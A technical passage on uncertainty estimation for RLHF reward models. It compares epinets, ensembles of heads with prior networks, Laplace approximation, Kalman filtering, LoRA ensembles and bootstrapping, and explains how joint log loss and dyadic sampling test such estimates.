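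An ensemble with prior functions competed more closely with the epinet than an ordinary ensemble did. Osband and colleagues call the epinet's results against it "still compelling", a weaker claim than they make about ordinary ensembles. This matters for reward models because the hundred heads of the 2026 design form an ensemble with prior functions. On ImageNet, the epinet had prior functions and the ensemble did not, so some of the gap between them may come from the prior functions rather than the epinet's structure.

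An epinet would also save less computation in a reward model than it did in the image experiments. Each member of the image ensembles was a complete network, so replacing 100 members with an epinet saved 99 passes. An ensemble of heads already runs the backbone only once, so switching to an epinet would save memory and some training work but hardly any time when scoring responses. The main reason to switch would be the hope of better uncertainty estimates, and results on image labels are only indirect evidence that an epinet would provide them for human preferences.

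Both of DeepMind's reward models use ensembles of heads rather than epinets, even though several members of each team also helped develop the epinet. Dwaracherla and colleagues call their ensemble "particularly simple" and cite the epinet work as evidence that other architectures offer a better balance of computation and quality. They also suggest building an ENN from transformer layers, which might help as the amount of feedback grows. The 2026 design kept the ensemble but added more heads and prior networks.

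An epinet also adds settings that the developer has to choose. In tests with ResNet-50, a longer index improved the joint predictions, and performance fell quickly when the prior function's output was too large. A second hidden layer made the joint predictions worse, though Osband and colleagues suspect that more tuning would have fixed this. The developer of a reward model would need to search over these settings separately, using human comparisons as the test data.

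### A Laplace approximation for the last layer

The Laplace approximation lets a developer add uncertainty estimates to an ordinary reward model that has already been trained. It treats the trained weights as the centre of a normal distribution and uses the curvature of the loss to set the distribution's width. The distribution is narrower for a weight if changing it raises the loss more steeply, because the data then determine that weight more precisely.

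For a linear head this takes only a short formula. Write $\delta_i$ for the difference between the two responses' embeddings in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ for the predicted probability of choosing the first response. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on the head's weights $w$, the curvature of the total loss is the matrix

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\delta_i\delta_i^\top,$$

and the approximate posterior is a normal distribution with mean $w_{\text{trained}}$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. For a new pair whose embeddings differ by $\delta$, the variance of the reward difference is $\delta^\top H^{-1}\delta$.

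Suppose $\lambda=1$ and raters have judged 100 pairs whose embeddings differ only in the first coordinate, by 1. If the model predicts 0.5 for every pair, each comparison adds 0.25 to the first entry of $H$. The variance for another pair with the same difference falls from 1 to $1/26$, or about 0.04. The variance for a pair that differs only in the second coordinate, also by 1, remains 1 because none of the judged pairs differed in that coordinate.

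The result is an ENN with a familiar shape. Drawing a standard normal list $z$ and setting the weights to $w_{\text{trained}} + H^{-1/2}z$ gives the reward

$$w_{\text{trained}}^\top\phi + \big(H^{-1/2}\phi\big)^\top z,$$

which is a base output plus a dot product with the index, as in an epinet. Here the correction comes from a formula instead of further training.

Restricting the method to the last layer keeps $H$ manageable. $H$ has about 262,000 entries for a head with 512 weights and 12.8 million for a linear head on a 3,584-number embedding. One of the two-layer heads in the 2026 design would require about 22 trillion entries, so the full calculation is practical only for a linear head.

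Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, applied it to a reward model built from Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters. They used PairRM, another trained reward model, in place of a human annotator. They compared reward models trained on responses chosen using the uncertainty estimates with reward models trained on randomly sampled responses, measuring how often each predicted PairRM's choice on new prompts. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the balance between strong responses and uncertain ones when choosing the second response, with $\alpha=1$ giving all the weight to strength.

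| Training comparisons | Runs | Random responses | Best Laplace setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 3 | 0.561 | 0.597 ($\alpha=0.5$) |
| 3,500 | 1 | 0.549 | 0.635 ($\alpha=1$) |

The smaller experiment gives modest support. All five values of $\alpha$ beat the baseline on average, but the best one leads by 3.6 percentage points, and the baseline's standard deviation across runs was 2.2. The larger gap in the second row comes from a single run, in which the best of the five settings gave no weight to variance when picking the second response. Every accuracy is also low, given that guessing would score 0.5. Cercola and colleagues didn't test an ensemble of heads on this task, so the results don't show whether the Laplace approximation is better or worse.

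The approximation also covered very few of the trained parameters. Cercola and colleagues describe the backbone as frozen when they introduce the method, but in the language experiment they trained its last two layers, which have about 6 million parameters. Their uncertainty estimate applies only to the roughly 512 weights of the head and treats the rest as known. Training the backbone also changes the embeddings of old comparisons, so recalculating $H$ requires another pass through all the data.

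The fixed size of $H$ is still an advantage over older Bayesian methods for learning from preferences, which need computation that grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. Cercola and colleagues compared their method with one of these on a standard test function with ten inputs. The older method ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while theirs handled all 4,000.

### Kalman filtering in a subspace

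Recalculating the curvature from all past comparisons is slow when feedback arrives one choice at a time. A Kalman filter avoids this by keeping a running mean and covariance and updating both after each observation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses a Kalman filter to track the weights of a reward model.

A covariance matrix for every weight would be too large, so they restrict the weights to

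$$\theta = \theta_* + A u,$$

where $\theta_*$ is a fixed starting point, $u$ is a list of 200 numbers and $A$ is a fixed matrix that translates those numbers into changes to the full network. To find $\theta_*$ and $A$, they first train the network normally on a small set of comparisons. The final weights become $\theta_*$, and the main directions in which the weights moved during training become the columns of $A$. The filter then keeps a normal distribution over $u$, with a covariance matrix of only 40,000 entries. Drawing $u$ from this distribution produces a particle.

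After a comparison, the filter moves the mean of $u$ in proportion to the gap between the observed choice (1 or 0) and its predicted probability, and reduces the variance in the direction that affected the prediction. For example, suppose $u$ has one coordinate, equal to the reward difference, with mean 0 and variance 1. The predicted probability is 0.5, and its slope with respect to $u$ is 0.25. If the filter assumes an observation noise of 0.25, choosing the first response moves the mean from 0 to 0.4 and reduces the variance to 0.8. The Laplace formula gives the same variance for one such comparison, $1/(1+0.25)$, so in this case the filter does the Laplace calculation one observation at a time.

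Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run or navigate a maze. Simulated raters compared short stretches of movement instead of text. The reward models had two hidden layers of 64 units and learned from 60 comparisons per task. The competing methods were an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation and a slower sampling method applied to the last layer.

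Averaged over the tasks, the filter predicted held-out choices at least as well as every competitor and trained about five times as fast as the ensemble. It was faster partly because it used only the newest comparison, while the other methods retrained on all the data so far. The filter could also draw 100 particles, compared with the ensemble's five, but it still did best when the researchers gave every method five. The choice of method made little difference to the performance of control policies trained on the learned rewards.

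The filter did less well on labels from real, crowd-sourced annotators. Neither it nor its competitors predicted their choices well, and Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences in the annotators' preferences. They designed the filter for one annotator because it keeps a single normal distribution, which can't represent two separate clusters of plausible reward functions.

Zhou and Biyik are also unsure whether the approach would work for reward models the size of large language models. One obstacle is the matrix $A$, which has 200 entries for every weight in the network, so storing it for a nine-billion-parameter model would take 1.8 trillion numbers. Applying the filter to just one of the 1,024-unit heads from the 2026 design would still take 944 million, more than the number of parameters in all 100 heads and 100 prior networks combined. A developer could use fewer directions, or generate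 random ones when needed. Random directions worked about as well as learned ones in Zhou and Biyik's tests when there were enough of them, but the networks were much smaller.

### Varying the backbone itself

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it practical to give each particle its own version of the backbone. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a correction $BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. A $3{,}584 \times 3{,}584$ matrix has 12.8 million entries, while a rank-16 correction has about 115,000 parameters. A LoRA ensemble trains a separate set of corrections and a separate head for each particle. With four such matrices in each of 42 layers, every particle adds about 19 million parameters.

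The particles of a LoRA ensemble can differ in how they embed responses as well as in how they score the embeddings. One particle might place two responses close together while another separates them, which is impossible for heads on a shared backbone because they all receive the same embeddings. However, a LoRA ensemble requires a full backbone pass for each particle and response.

Dropout needs no new parameters, since each random mask defines a particle. If the masks affect only the head, the particles can share a backbone pass, but if they affect the backbone, each mask requires its own pass. Both responses in a pair need the same mask, for the same reason they need the same $z$, but standard software usually draws a new mask for every input. In the control tasks of Zhou and Biyik, dropout was slower to train than the Kalman filter and no better at predicting choices. Variation across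 masks also may not disappear as data accumulate, as in the earlier one-unit example.

To compare the costs, take the nine-billion-parameter backbone with its 3,584-number embedding and suppose the developer wants to score 16 responses under 100 particles.

| Design | Extra numbers to store | Backbone passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 complete models | 891 billion | 1,600 |
| 100 LoRA particles, rank 16 | 1.9 billion | 1,600 |
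| Dropout inside the backbone | none | 1,600 |
| 100 heads with prior networks | 575 million | 16 |
| Laplace approximation on a linear head | 13 million | 16 |
| Epinet with a 30-number index | 0.4 million | 16 |

The three designs with 16 passes take almost the same time to run, so the quality of each design's uncertainty estimates matters more than the design's size. Of the three, the ensemble of heads has been tested most extensively on language models, including in one experiment with a nine-billion-parameter model and 200,000 training prompts. The Laplace experiments used a 70-million-parameter model and at most 3,500 comparisons.

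A LoRA ensemble is worth its extra passes only if disagreement about the embedding would change which comparisons a developer collects. Asghari and colleagues suggest modelling uncertainty deeper in the reward model as future work. Using ten LoRA particles would cut the count to 160 passes, but variance estimates from so few particles are noisier.

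## Training the network so that disagreement reflects missing data

An ENN is usually trained to minimize the cross-entropy averaged over values of $z$. This loss is lowest when every particle makes the best available prediction, so it does not encourage the particles to differ. With linear heads and a penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum. Ten heads trained on the same comparisons therefore converge to the same weights, wherever they started, and agree even about responses unlike anything in the data. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) proves the equivalent result for linear regression.

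Heads with hidden layers can settle at different low points of the training loss, so random starting weights produce some disagreement. In the 2022 experiments, networks that differed only in their starting weights made better joint predictions than a single network. Adding a different fixed random function to each network improved joint predictions much further.

### Disagreement that data can remove

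That fixed random function is itself a network, called a prior function. Each particle's reward is the sum of its prior function and a trainable network. Suppose two particles' prior functions put the reward difference between the two necklace answers at $+1.5$ and $-1.5$, while the comparisons favour a difference of 0.4. Training moves the trainable networks' differences to $-1.1$ and $+1.9$, so both particles give 0.4. If the comparisons provide no information about two answers on tax law, training doesn't cancel the prior functions there, and the particles continue to disagree.

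This works only if the trainable network generalises sensibly. If it cancels the prior functions on every topic after a few comparisons about gifts, the particles' predictions agree too soon. If it isn't flexible enough to cancel them, the disagreement remains no matter how many comparisons are added.

A developer can get a similar effect without a prior network by penalising each particle for moving away from its own random starting weights. In a linear model the two methods are identical. If a particle's weights are $\theta = \tilde\theta + u$, where $\tilde\theta$ is the random start, then $\tilde\theta^\top x$ is a prior function and $\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|^2$ is an ordinary penalty on the trainable part $u$. In deeper networks the methods can give different results. A prior network also adds computation to every prediction, whereas the starting weights are needed only during training.

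The bootstrap changes the data instead. For numerical labels, each particle gets its own copy with random noise added. For choices, a common version randomly gives each comparison a weight of 0 or 2, separately for each particle, and keeps those weights throughout training. Suppose 60 of 100 raters chose the first response in a pair, which implies a reward difference of $\ln(60/40) = 0.41$. One particle might keep 31 choices of the first response and 19 of the second, for a difference of 0.49, while another might keep 28 and 24, for a difference of 0.15. The particles disagree by about as much as separate samples of raters would.

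An epinet's index is continuous, so a developer can't list its values and assign data to each one. Osband and colleagues instead give each comparison $i$ a fixed random unit vector $c_i$. The loss under index $z$ includes the comparison only if $c_i^\top z$ is above a threshold. Each $z$ therefore always excludes the same comparisons, and the threshold sets what share of them is excluded.

### One parameter, four observations

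A problem with one unknown number $\theta$ shows how much disagreement each method contributes. Here $\theta$ is how much better one response is than another, and four raters each estimate it numerically. Before seeing any data, the developer believes $\theta$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each estimate $y_i$ equals $\theta$ plus independent normal noise with variance 1. Bayes' rule gives a posterior variance of $1/(1+4) = 0.2$.

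Each particle gets a random prior draw $\tilde\theta$ and random noise $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_4$, all from the standard normal distribution, and minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\big(\theta - y_i - \varepsilon_i\big)^2 + \big(\theta-\tilde\theta\big)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i (y_i+\varepsilon_i) + \tilde\theta}{5}.$$

If the estimates add up to 8, the particles average 1.6, which is also the posterior mean. A particle whose noise adds up to $-1$ and whose prior draw is 0.5 ends at 1.5. The numerator contains five independent random terms, each with variance 1. The variance across particles is therefore $5/25 = 0.2$, which equals the posterior variance.

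If every particle uses the original data and only the prior draws differ, the variance is $1/25 = 0.04$. If the data noise differs but every particle is pulled towards zero, the variance is $4/25 = 0.16$. If neither the prior draws nor the data noise differs, it is 0. The same calculation works for any number of observations.

| Observations | Both (equal to the posterior variance) | Prior draws only | Data noise only |
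|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

With data noise alone, the particles show no uncertainty before the first observation, when uncertainty should be greatest. With prior draws alone, their variance is the square of the correct variance, so it starts out right but falls too fast. After 99 observations, their standard deviation is 0.01 when it should be 0.1.

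In 2022, Dwaracherla and colleagues proved that the match between particles and posterior holds for linear regression with any number of parameters, not just one, even when some inputs have noisier labels than others. The developer has to know the prior variance and each input's noise variance, and the ensemble has to be very large for its members to show the full distribution.

### What Theorem 4 proves

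Theorem 4 of Osband and colleagues extends this result from an ensemble to an epinet, where one set of weights has to produce every particle. The true function is $\nu^\top x$, with each entry of $\nu$ drawn from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_0^2$, and the labels have normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The network is

$$f(x,z) = \zeta^\top x + z^\top \eta x + \sigma_0 z^\top P_0 x,$$

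where the vector $\zeta$ and the matrix $\eta$ are trainable, and $P_0$ is a fixed matrix whose columns are random vectors of length 1. The last term is the prior function. Training minimises the average over $z$ of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i,z) - y_i - \sigma c_i^\top z\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}\big(\|\zeta\|^2+\|\eta\|^2\big).$$

According to the theorem, as the index gets longer, the distribution of the trained function $f(\cdot,z)$ converges to the exact Bayesian posterior for the true function.

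The loss trains each particle to predict only one label at a time. The joint predictions come from $\sigma c_i^\top z$ and the prior function, which correspond to the data noise and the prior draw in the one-parameter example. Each $c_i^\top z$ is standard normal, but two of them are independent only if their vectors $c_i$ are perpendicular. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular when they have many entries, which is why the theorem requires a long index $z$.

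In the one-parameter example, the variance across particles is $\|c_1+c_2+c_3+c_4+p_0\|^2/25$, where $p_0$ is the single column of $P_0$. If the index has only one entry, each vector is $+1$ or $-1$, and the variance can only be 0.04, 0.36 or 1. These values average 0.2 over the random choice of signs, but a given network has only one of them. With 30 entries, the length of the ImageNet epinet's index, the variance is typically within about 0.05 of 0.2.

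The theorem supports the idea but doesn't guarantee that it works for reward models. The proof assumes a linear network, known variances and training that reaches the exact minimum. It doesn't apply to deep networks, because their features change during training and their loss can have many minima.

The algebra also fails for binary choices, even with a linear head. Suppose raters preferred the first of two responses in all three comparisons. Large positive reward differences then all fit the data almost equally well, while negative differences fit worse as they become more negative, so the posterior is skewed rather than normal. The bootstrap drops some of these wins for some particles but never adds a loss, so it can't account for the possibility that a fourth rater might prefer the second response.

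With many comparisons, though, the cross-entropy loss is nearly quadratic near its minimum, and the one-parameter result holds approximately. In the earlier Laplace example with 100 comparisons, the variance of the reward difference was $1/26$, or 0.038. A large ensemble with both prior draws and a bootstrap would give about the same variance. An ensemble with prior draws alone would give about $1/26^2$, or 0.0015.

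### Ten heads on a frozen backbone

In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues used the pull towards starting weights. Their loss is

$$\lambda\,\|\theta-\tilde\theta\| + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_Z}\big[\mathcal{L}_z(\theta)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_z$ is the total cross-entropy loss under index $z$ and $\tilde\theta$ contains the starting weights of all ten heads. The distance appears without a square, although the penalty in their ordinary reward model has one, so the missing square may be a misprint.

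After every 32 comparisons, they added the new data to a replay buffer, which held the latest 3,200 comparisons. They then updated the heads on random batches of 32 from the buffer. They tried 1, 10 and 100 updates per round, and most versions of the system overfitted beyond some point.

The strength of the pull, $\lambda = 32\lambda'/n$, fell as data accumulated. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons collected so far, and $\lambda'$ is a constant that the researchers tuned between 0.1 and 1,000. The formula makes sense because a batch of 32 contains $32/n$ of the data, so it should carry the same share of the prior's influence. With $\lambda'=1$, $\lambda$ falls from 1 after the first round to 0.01 after 3,200 comparisons and 0.0008 after 40,000.

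Without this decay, more data wouldn't reduce the disagreement. If each particle in the one-parameter example minimises the average squared error plus a fixed penalty $\lambda(\theta-\tilde\theta)^2$, the variance from the prior draws is $\lambda^2/(1+\lambda)^2$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, this variance is 0.04 whether there are four observations or four million. *RewardUQ* uses a loss of this form, averaging the cross-entropy over the dataset and adding a penalty whose strength does not depend on the dataset's size. This can work for a fixed dataset, where the developer can tune the strength, but if the developer keeps collecting comparisons, the disagreement might never fade.

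The decay assumes that the loss includes every comparison seen so far, but the replay buffer holds only 3,200. After 40,000 comparisons, the pull is as weak as it should be if all 40,000 were still in the loss. The heads retain what they learned from discarded comparisons only in their current weights, and training on newer data can overwrite it. When that happens, the heads should disagree more again, but the weak pull does little to restore that disagreement.

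The researchers also tuned an output scale, which controls how much the particles differ. They tried 0.1, 1 and 10 for each exploration method and kept the value that performed best.

### A hundred heads while the backbone trains

In 2026, Asghari and colleagues used fixed prior networks instead. After each batch of 64 choices, they updated the reward model in two stages. First, they trained the point-estimate head and the backbone together on the usual cross-entropy loss. Then they froze the backbone and updated each of the 100 trainable heads separately, using the same choices and the reward from that head's own particle.

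Freezing the backbone in the second stage keeps the random prior networks from influencing the embeddings. Each trainable head has to cancel a different random function. If the heads' gradients also updated the backbone, the embeddings would adapt partly to cancelling those functions rather than only to predicting raters' choices. The stop gradient in an epinet serves the same purpose.

Asghari and colleagues don't mention pulling the weights towards their starting values. They use AdamW, an optimiser that can shrink weights towards zero at every step, which would act as a penalty on the trainable part of each particle, but they don't give the strength of this shrinkage. If each batch produces one update, as their description suggests, the trainable heads have had only about 310 updates after 20,000 choices. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unfinished training, because a head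 may not have finished cancelling its prior function on questions where there is already enough data to determine the answer.

### What the bootstrap would add

Neither procedure appears to include a bootstrap. The 2024 loss uses the same comparisons, with the same weights, for every head. The 2026 description also applies one loss and one set of choices to every head, but Asghari and colleagues say they left out details needed to reproduce their results, and a bootstrap could be one of them. They took their ensemble design from a 2018 paper by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, whose method combined random priors with a bootstrap, as the tutorial *Randomized prior functions in PyTorch* explains.

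If all the disagreement comes from random starts or prior networks, the one-parameter example suggests that the reward model will be too confident wherever it has a lot of data. This can matter even to a developer who only wants to find the most uncertain pair of responses. Squaring the variance of a single parameter doesn't change which variance is larger, but pairs differ in many directions at once, and then the order can change.

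Suppose the correct posterior variance of a linear head's weight is 0.5 in a direction with little data and 0.1 in a direction with more. The responses in pair A differ by 1 in the first direction, and those in pair B differ by 3 in the second. The correct variances of the reward difference are 0.5 for A and $9\times0.1 = 0.9$ for B, so B is more uncertain. With prior draws alone, the variances are 0.25 for A and $9\times0.01 = 0.09$ for B, so A appears more uncertain. Leaving out the bootstrap therefore directs feedback towards pairs that differ in unfamiliar features, even when there is more to learn from a pair with a large difference in a more familiar feature.

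A larger prior scale doesn't fix this, because it multiplies both variances by the same factor. The 2022 study gives a general bound for linear regression. Let $\gamma_i$ be the average ratio of signal to noise in direction $i$ across a set of $T$ observations, and let $\bar\gamma$ be the mean of these ratios over all $d$ directions. If an ensemble uses prior draws but no bootstrap, and its average matches the posterior mean, then its expected distance from the posterior, measured as a KL divergence, is at least

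$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\frac{1+T\bar\gamma}{1+T\gamma_i}.$$

This is zero if all the ratios are equal. With two directions and ratios of 1.9 and 0.1, it is 0.79 after 100 observations and approaches 0.83 as the data grow, so more data doesn't eliminate it. The ratios can be unequal because some labels are noisier, or because the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, as language-model embeddings usually do.

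The experiments with neural networks agree with the theory, although they used classification labels rather than human preferences. On synthetic problems from the Neural Testbed, Dwaracherla and colleagues found in 2022 that a bootstrap added nothing to prior functions when they tuned the settings for each problem, but helped when they used the same settings for every problem. Even after tuning, the bootstrap improved joint predictions when they flipped 25% of the training labels in only one class.

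Ensembles of ten networks gave a similar result on CIFAR-10. On the original data, the bootstrap had no advantage over well-tuned prior functions, and training each network on only half the examples made predictions worse. When the researchers corrupted a quarter of the labels in five of the ten classes, prior functions barely improved on random starting weights, but training each network on 75% or 90% of the examples clearly improved the joint predictions.

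Those percentages are a compromise between reproducing the sampling noise and giving each particle more data. If a particle keeps each example with probability $p$ and gives the kept examples weight $1/p$, an example's weight has variance $(1-p)/p$. In the linear approximation, the particles reproduce the full sampling noise when this variance is 1, which requires $p=0.5$. At $p=0.9$ the variance is only $1/9$, but each particle trains on nearly all the data. With small ensembles of large networks, the extra data seem to have mattered more than reproducing the full noise.

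Human preferences resemble the corrupted labels more than the original ones. People nearly always give the same label to the same photograph, which may be why Osband and colleagues got good results on ImageNet without a bootstrap. In the 2024 reward-model experiments, the simulated rater gave the same answer twice with an average probability of only 0.62, about what a 75–25 split among raters would produce, and this probability varied considerably between queries. The amount of data also grows during an RLHF run while the prior scale typically stays fixed, which is similar to using one setting for problems of different sizes. A bootstrap would therefore probably help these reward models, and it would add almost no overhead, but neither paper reports testing one.

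### How the prior scale sets the uncertainty

Before any comparisons arrive, the size of the prior functions' outputs alone determines how much the particles disagree. Suppose the reward difference for a typical pair is normally distributed around zero across particles.

| Standard deviation of the reward difference | Standard deviation of the choice probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
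| 10 | 0.46 |

At the smallest scale, the particles all predict probabilities close to 0.5, as if raters were already known to be evenly split. At the largest scale, about 83% of the particles give one response at least a 0.9 probability of being chosen, but the favored response varies between particles. An intermediate scale represents the more reasonable belief that raters probably have a moderate preference in an unknown direction.

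Later in training, the effect of the prior scale depends on the method. In the one-parameter example with both prior draws and data noise, increasing the prior variance from 1 to 100 and weakening the penalty to match raises the posterior variance after four observations only from 0.2 to 0.249. With prior draws alone and an unchanged penalty, the same increase raises the posterior variance from 0.04 to 4. Without a bootstrap, a badly chosen scale distorts the uncertainty estimates even where data are plentiful.

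When Osband and colleagues varied the scale of the prior functions on the Neural Testbed, smaller scales improved predictions of single labels, but joint predictions got worse if the scale was either too small or too large. The penalty on the weights also worked best at a middle strength. A developer who tunes only for single labels could therefore choose too small a scale and lose much of the variation that the prior functions were meant to provide, so joint log loss is a safer measure.

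### Fixed prior networks on a moving backbone

In the 2026 design, the prior functions can change during training even though their weights are fixed. Each prior network takes the backbone's embedding as input, and the backbone changes after every batch, so the same text can get a different prior reward later in training.

A linear example shows how a backbone update can create or remove disagreement. Suppose two particles both have weight 2 on the first coordinate of the embedding, which comparisons have determined. On the second coordinate, which comparisons have not determined, their weights are $+1$ and $-1$. For a pair that differs by $(1,0)$, both particles predict a reward difference of 2 and a choice probability of 0.88. If a backbone update changes the pair's difference to $(1,0.5)$, the predicted probabilities become 0.92 and 0.82, so the particles now disagree about a pair they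 had agreed on. If an update instead shrinks an unfamiliar pair's difference from $(0,1)$ to $(0,0.1)$, the probabilities move from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.52 and 0.48, and most of the disagreement disappears without any relevant comparisons.

Some of these changes may be justified. If the backbone has learned a new distinction between two responses, the particles should disagree about how raters value it. But earlier comparisons may already contain evidence about that distinction, and heads trained only on each new batch won't use it.

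Asghari and colleagues don't report how much their particles' disagreement shifts in this way. The 2024 reward model didn't have this problem because its backbone was frozen. In Osband and colleagues' experiments, the prior networks took either the raw input or features from a frozen network, so they were fixed functions of the input. A developer of a reward model could do the same by running the prior networks on embeddings from a frozen copy of the original backbone, but this would require a second backbone pass for each response.

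Another option is to retrain the trainable heads on stored comparisons from time to time. Refreshing the embeddings for 20,000 comparisons would take 40,000 backbone passes, about as many as the 2026 system uses to score candidate responses for 39 batches. Retraining would let the heads cancel their prior functions again wherever old comparisons still apply, but it wouldn't restore disagreement that vanished because the backbone moved two embeddings closer together.

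## Testing whether the uncertainty estimates can be trusted

A developer can check an ordinary reward model by holding out some comparisons and counting how often the chosen response gets the higher reward. A finer check is the marginal log loss, which is the training cross-entropy loss computed on the held-out comparisons. Neither check can test epistemic uncertainty, because both score one label at a time. Models A and B from the earlier example would get the same score, although only Model B's predictions would change with more data.

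A useful test therefore has to score several labels together. Osband and colleagues justify this with two theorems about decisions.

### What marginal predictions leave out

Theorem 1 shows that for some decisions, perfect marginal predictions are no better than random guessing. The simplest case has two labels, one from each of two raters judging the same pair of responses. The raters always agree and are equally likely to choose either response. An agent guesses each rater's choice and earns 1 if exactly one guess is right and 0 otherwise.

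The best action is to name a different response for each rater. Because the raters agree, exactly one guess is right whichever response they choose, so this action always earns 1. Naming the same response twice always earns 0.

An agent with perfect marginal predictions gives each response a probability of 0.5 for each rater. If it multiplies these probabilities, each of the four combinations of choices gets 0.25, and the raters appear to agree only half the time. Every action then has an expected reward of 0.5, so the agent picks one at random. Half the actions earn 1 and half earn 0, so the agent averages 0.5, the same as it would without predictions.

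The payoff rule is artificial, but hedging has the same structure. A backup is useful only if it works when the original fails, and their separate failure rates don't show whether it will.

The theorem doesn't establish how common such decisions are, and the size of the loss depends on the number of labels. With ten labels, the same construction gives the agent 0.9 instead of the best possible 1. Many decisions also need only marginal predictions. For example, a developer can ignore correlations between users' choices when picking the response that the next user is most likely to prefer. But these correlations matter when choosing what to learn, because a label is informative only through what it implies about other labels.

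Theorem 2 gives a guarantee in the other direction. Let $P$ be the correct joint prediction given the training data and $\hat P$ the model's joint prediction. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent takes the action that looks best under $\hat P$, then

$$\text{expected reward} \;\ge\; \text{best possible} - \sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \hat P)\big]}.$$

The KL divergence here is the model's expected joint log loss minus the lowest joint log loss that any model could achieve with the same training data. Wen and colleagues prove that if this gap is small, an agent using the model does well on every decision that depends on the labels, whatever the payoff rule.

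The bound is loose, though. In the two-rater example the divergence is $\ln 2 = 0.69$, so the bound allows the agent to lose up to 1.18 in reward, which is more than it could possibly lose. The divergence has to be 0.005 or less to guarantee a reward within 0.1 of the best. On real data $P$ is unknown, so nobody can calculate the divergence. Theorem 2 is a reason to prefer the model with the lower joint loss, but a developer can't use it to determine whether that loss is low enough.

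### Ten labels on two pairs

For $\tau$ observed choices, the joint log loss is

$$-\ln \hat P(c_1,\dots,c_\tau),$$

where $\hat P$ is again the model's joint prediction.

Suppose ten raters judge one pair of responses. An ordinary model that predicts 0.5 gives any particular sequence of choices a probability of $0.5^{10}$, for a loss of 6.93. Suppose an ENN has two equally likely particles, one predicting 0.8 for the first response and the other 0.2. If eight raters choose the first response, the ENN's loss is 5.70, lower than the ordinary model's. If the raters split five to five, its loss is 9.16, which is higher. Averaged over many pairs, the joint log loss therefore penalises a model for expressing uncertainty about well-established splits, as well as for failing to express uncertainty where it exists.

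The ten labels in this example are all on one pair. Ten randomly chosen pairs would make a much less useful test. They might concern topics as unrelated as necklaces, tax law and sorting algorithms, and knowing the choice on one pair would barely help predict the others. Even an ideal joint prediction would then be close to the product of the marginal predictions, so an ordinary model would score nearly as well as an ideal ENN.

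The problem gets worse as the number of input dimensions grows. If a linear head is equally uncertain in every direction, the correlation between the reward differences of two random pairs is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the embedding. That is 0.71 with two dimensions and 0.017 with 3,584. Real embeddings vary mostly in fewer directions, so the correlations would be higher, but many random pairs would still be almost unrelated. Larger batches would contain more related pairs, but the computation needed for the test grows exponentially with batch size.

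*Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) proposes a method called dyadic sampling, which requires less computation. The tester randomly draws two inputs, called anchors, and fills a batch of ten by picking one of them at random ten times. The tester then computes the joint log loss for the ten labels, repeats this with many pairs of anchors and averages the results. For a reward model, each anchor is a prompt with two responses. A batch contains about five labels for each anchor, and labels for the same anchor are correlated whenever its choice probability is uncertain.

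Using this method, the paper found that approaches to estimating uncertainty differed significantly in their joint predictions on real datasets. Scores on the Neural Testbed's synthetic problems also strongly predicted scores on real data.

Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a model could "cheat" when a test repeats the same inputs, by recognising exact copies and correlating its predictions for those alone. To check for this, they randomly cropped and flipped each copy of an image in the ImageNet test. The joint losses rose, but the ResNets with epinets still did much better than the ensembles and the ordinary ResNets. A developer testing a reward model could reword the responses instead, as long as this doesn't change which response raters prefer.

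### The reward model after 40,000 comparisons

Dwaracherla and colleagues applied dyadic sampling to the ten-head ENN reward model from their 2024 experiments. They trained it and an ordinary reward model on 40,000 comparisons each, then measured the marginal and joint losses of both models. The marginal losses were similar, but the ENN's joint loss was much lower. They call this a sanity check that the ten heads produce meaningful uncertainty estimates.

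The ordinary model gives only one probability per pair, however wide its hidden layers are. In these experiments, the researchers tried widths from 128 to 2,048 units and found no substantial improvement in joint loss, so the model's poor result wasn't simply due to its small size.

The check is fairly easy to pass. The ENN only had to beat a model that treats all labels as independent, so the result shows that the heads' disagreement is informative but not that it has the right size. An ensemble whose disagreement was half as large as it should be might also have passed. The researchers also used the joint loss to choose the learning rate for both models, so the check wasn't independent of the tuning.

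The researchers scored the predictions against their simulated rater's choice probabilities, rather than against one recorded choice per pair. This detail is essential for anyone who repeats the test with human preferences, because most preference datasets have only one choice per pair, and copying it five times to fill a batch would give the wrong model a better score.

Suppose raters are evenly split on a pair of responses and the dataset contains one rater's choice. A correct model predicts 0.5 with certainty, and its loss on five copies of that choice is 3.47. A model with two particles at 0.99 and 0.01 wrongly represents the split as ignorance about which response raters prefer, yet its loss is only 0.74, because five copies of one label are indistinguishable from the labels of five raters who agree. If the labels instead come from five independent raters who split three to two, the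 correct model's loss is still 3.47 and the other model's is 9.92.

In the ImageNet test, each image has only one label, which the tester repeats. This does little harm because people mostly agree on how to label photographs. Preferences vary more between people, so a developer needs several independent judgements of each test pair. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, so two pairs would provide a batch of eight labels.

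### Whether a lower joint loss brings better decisions

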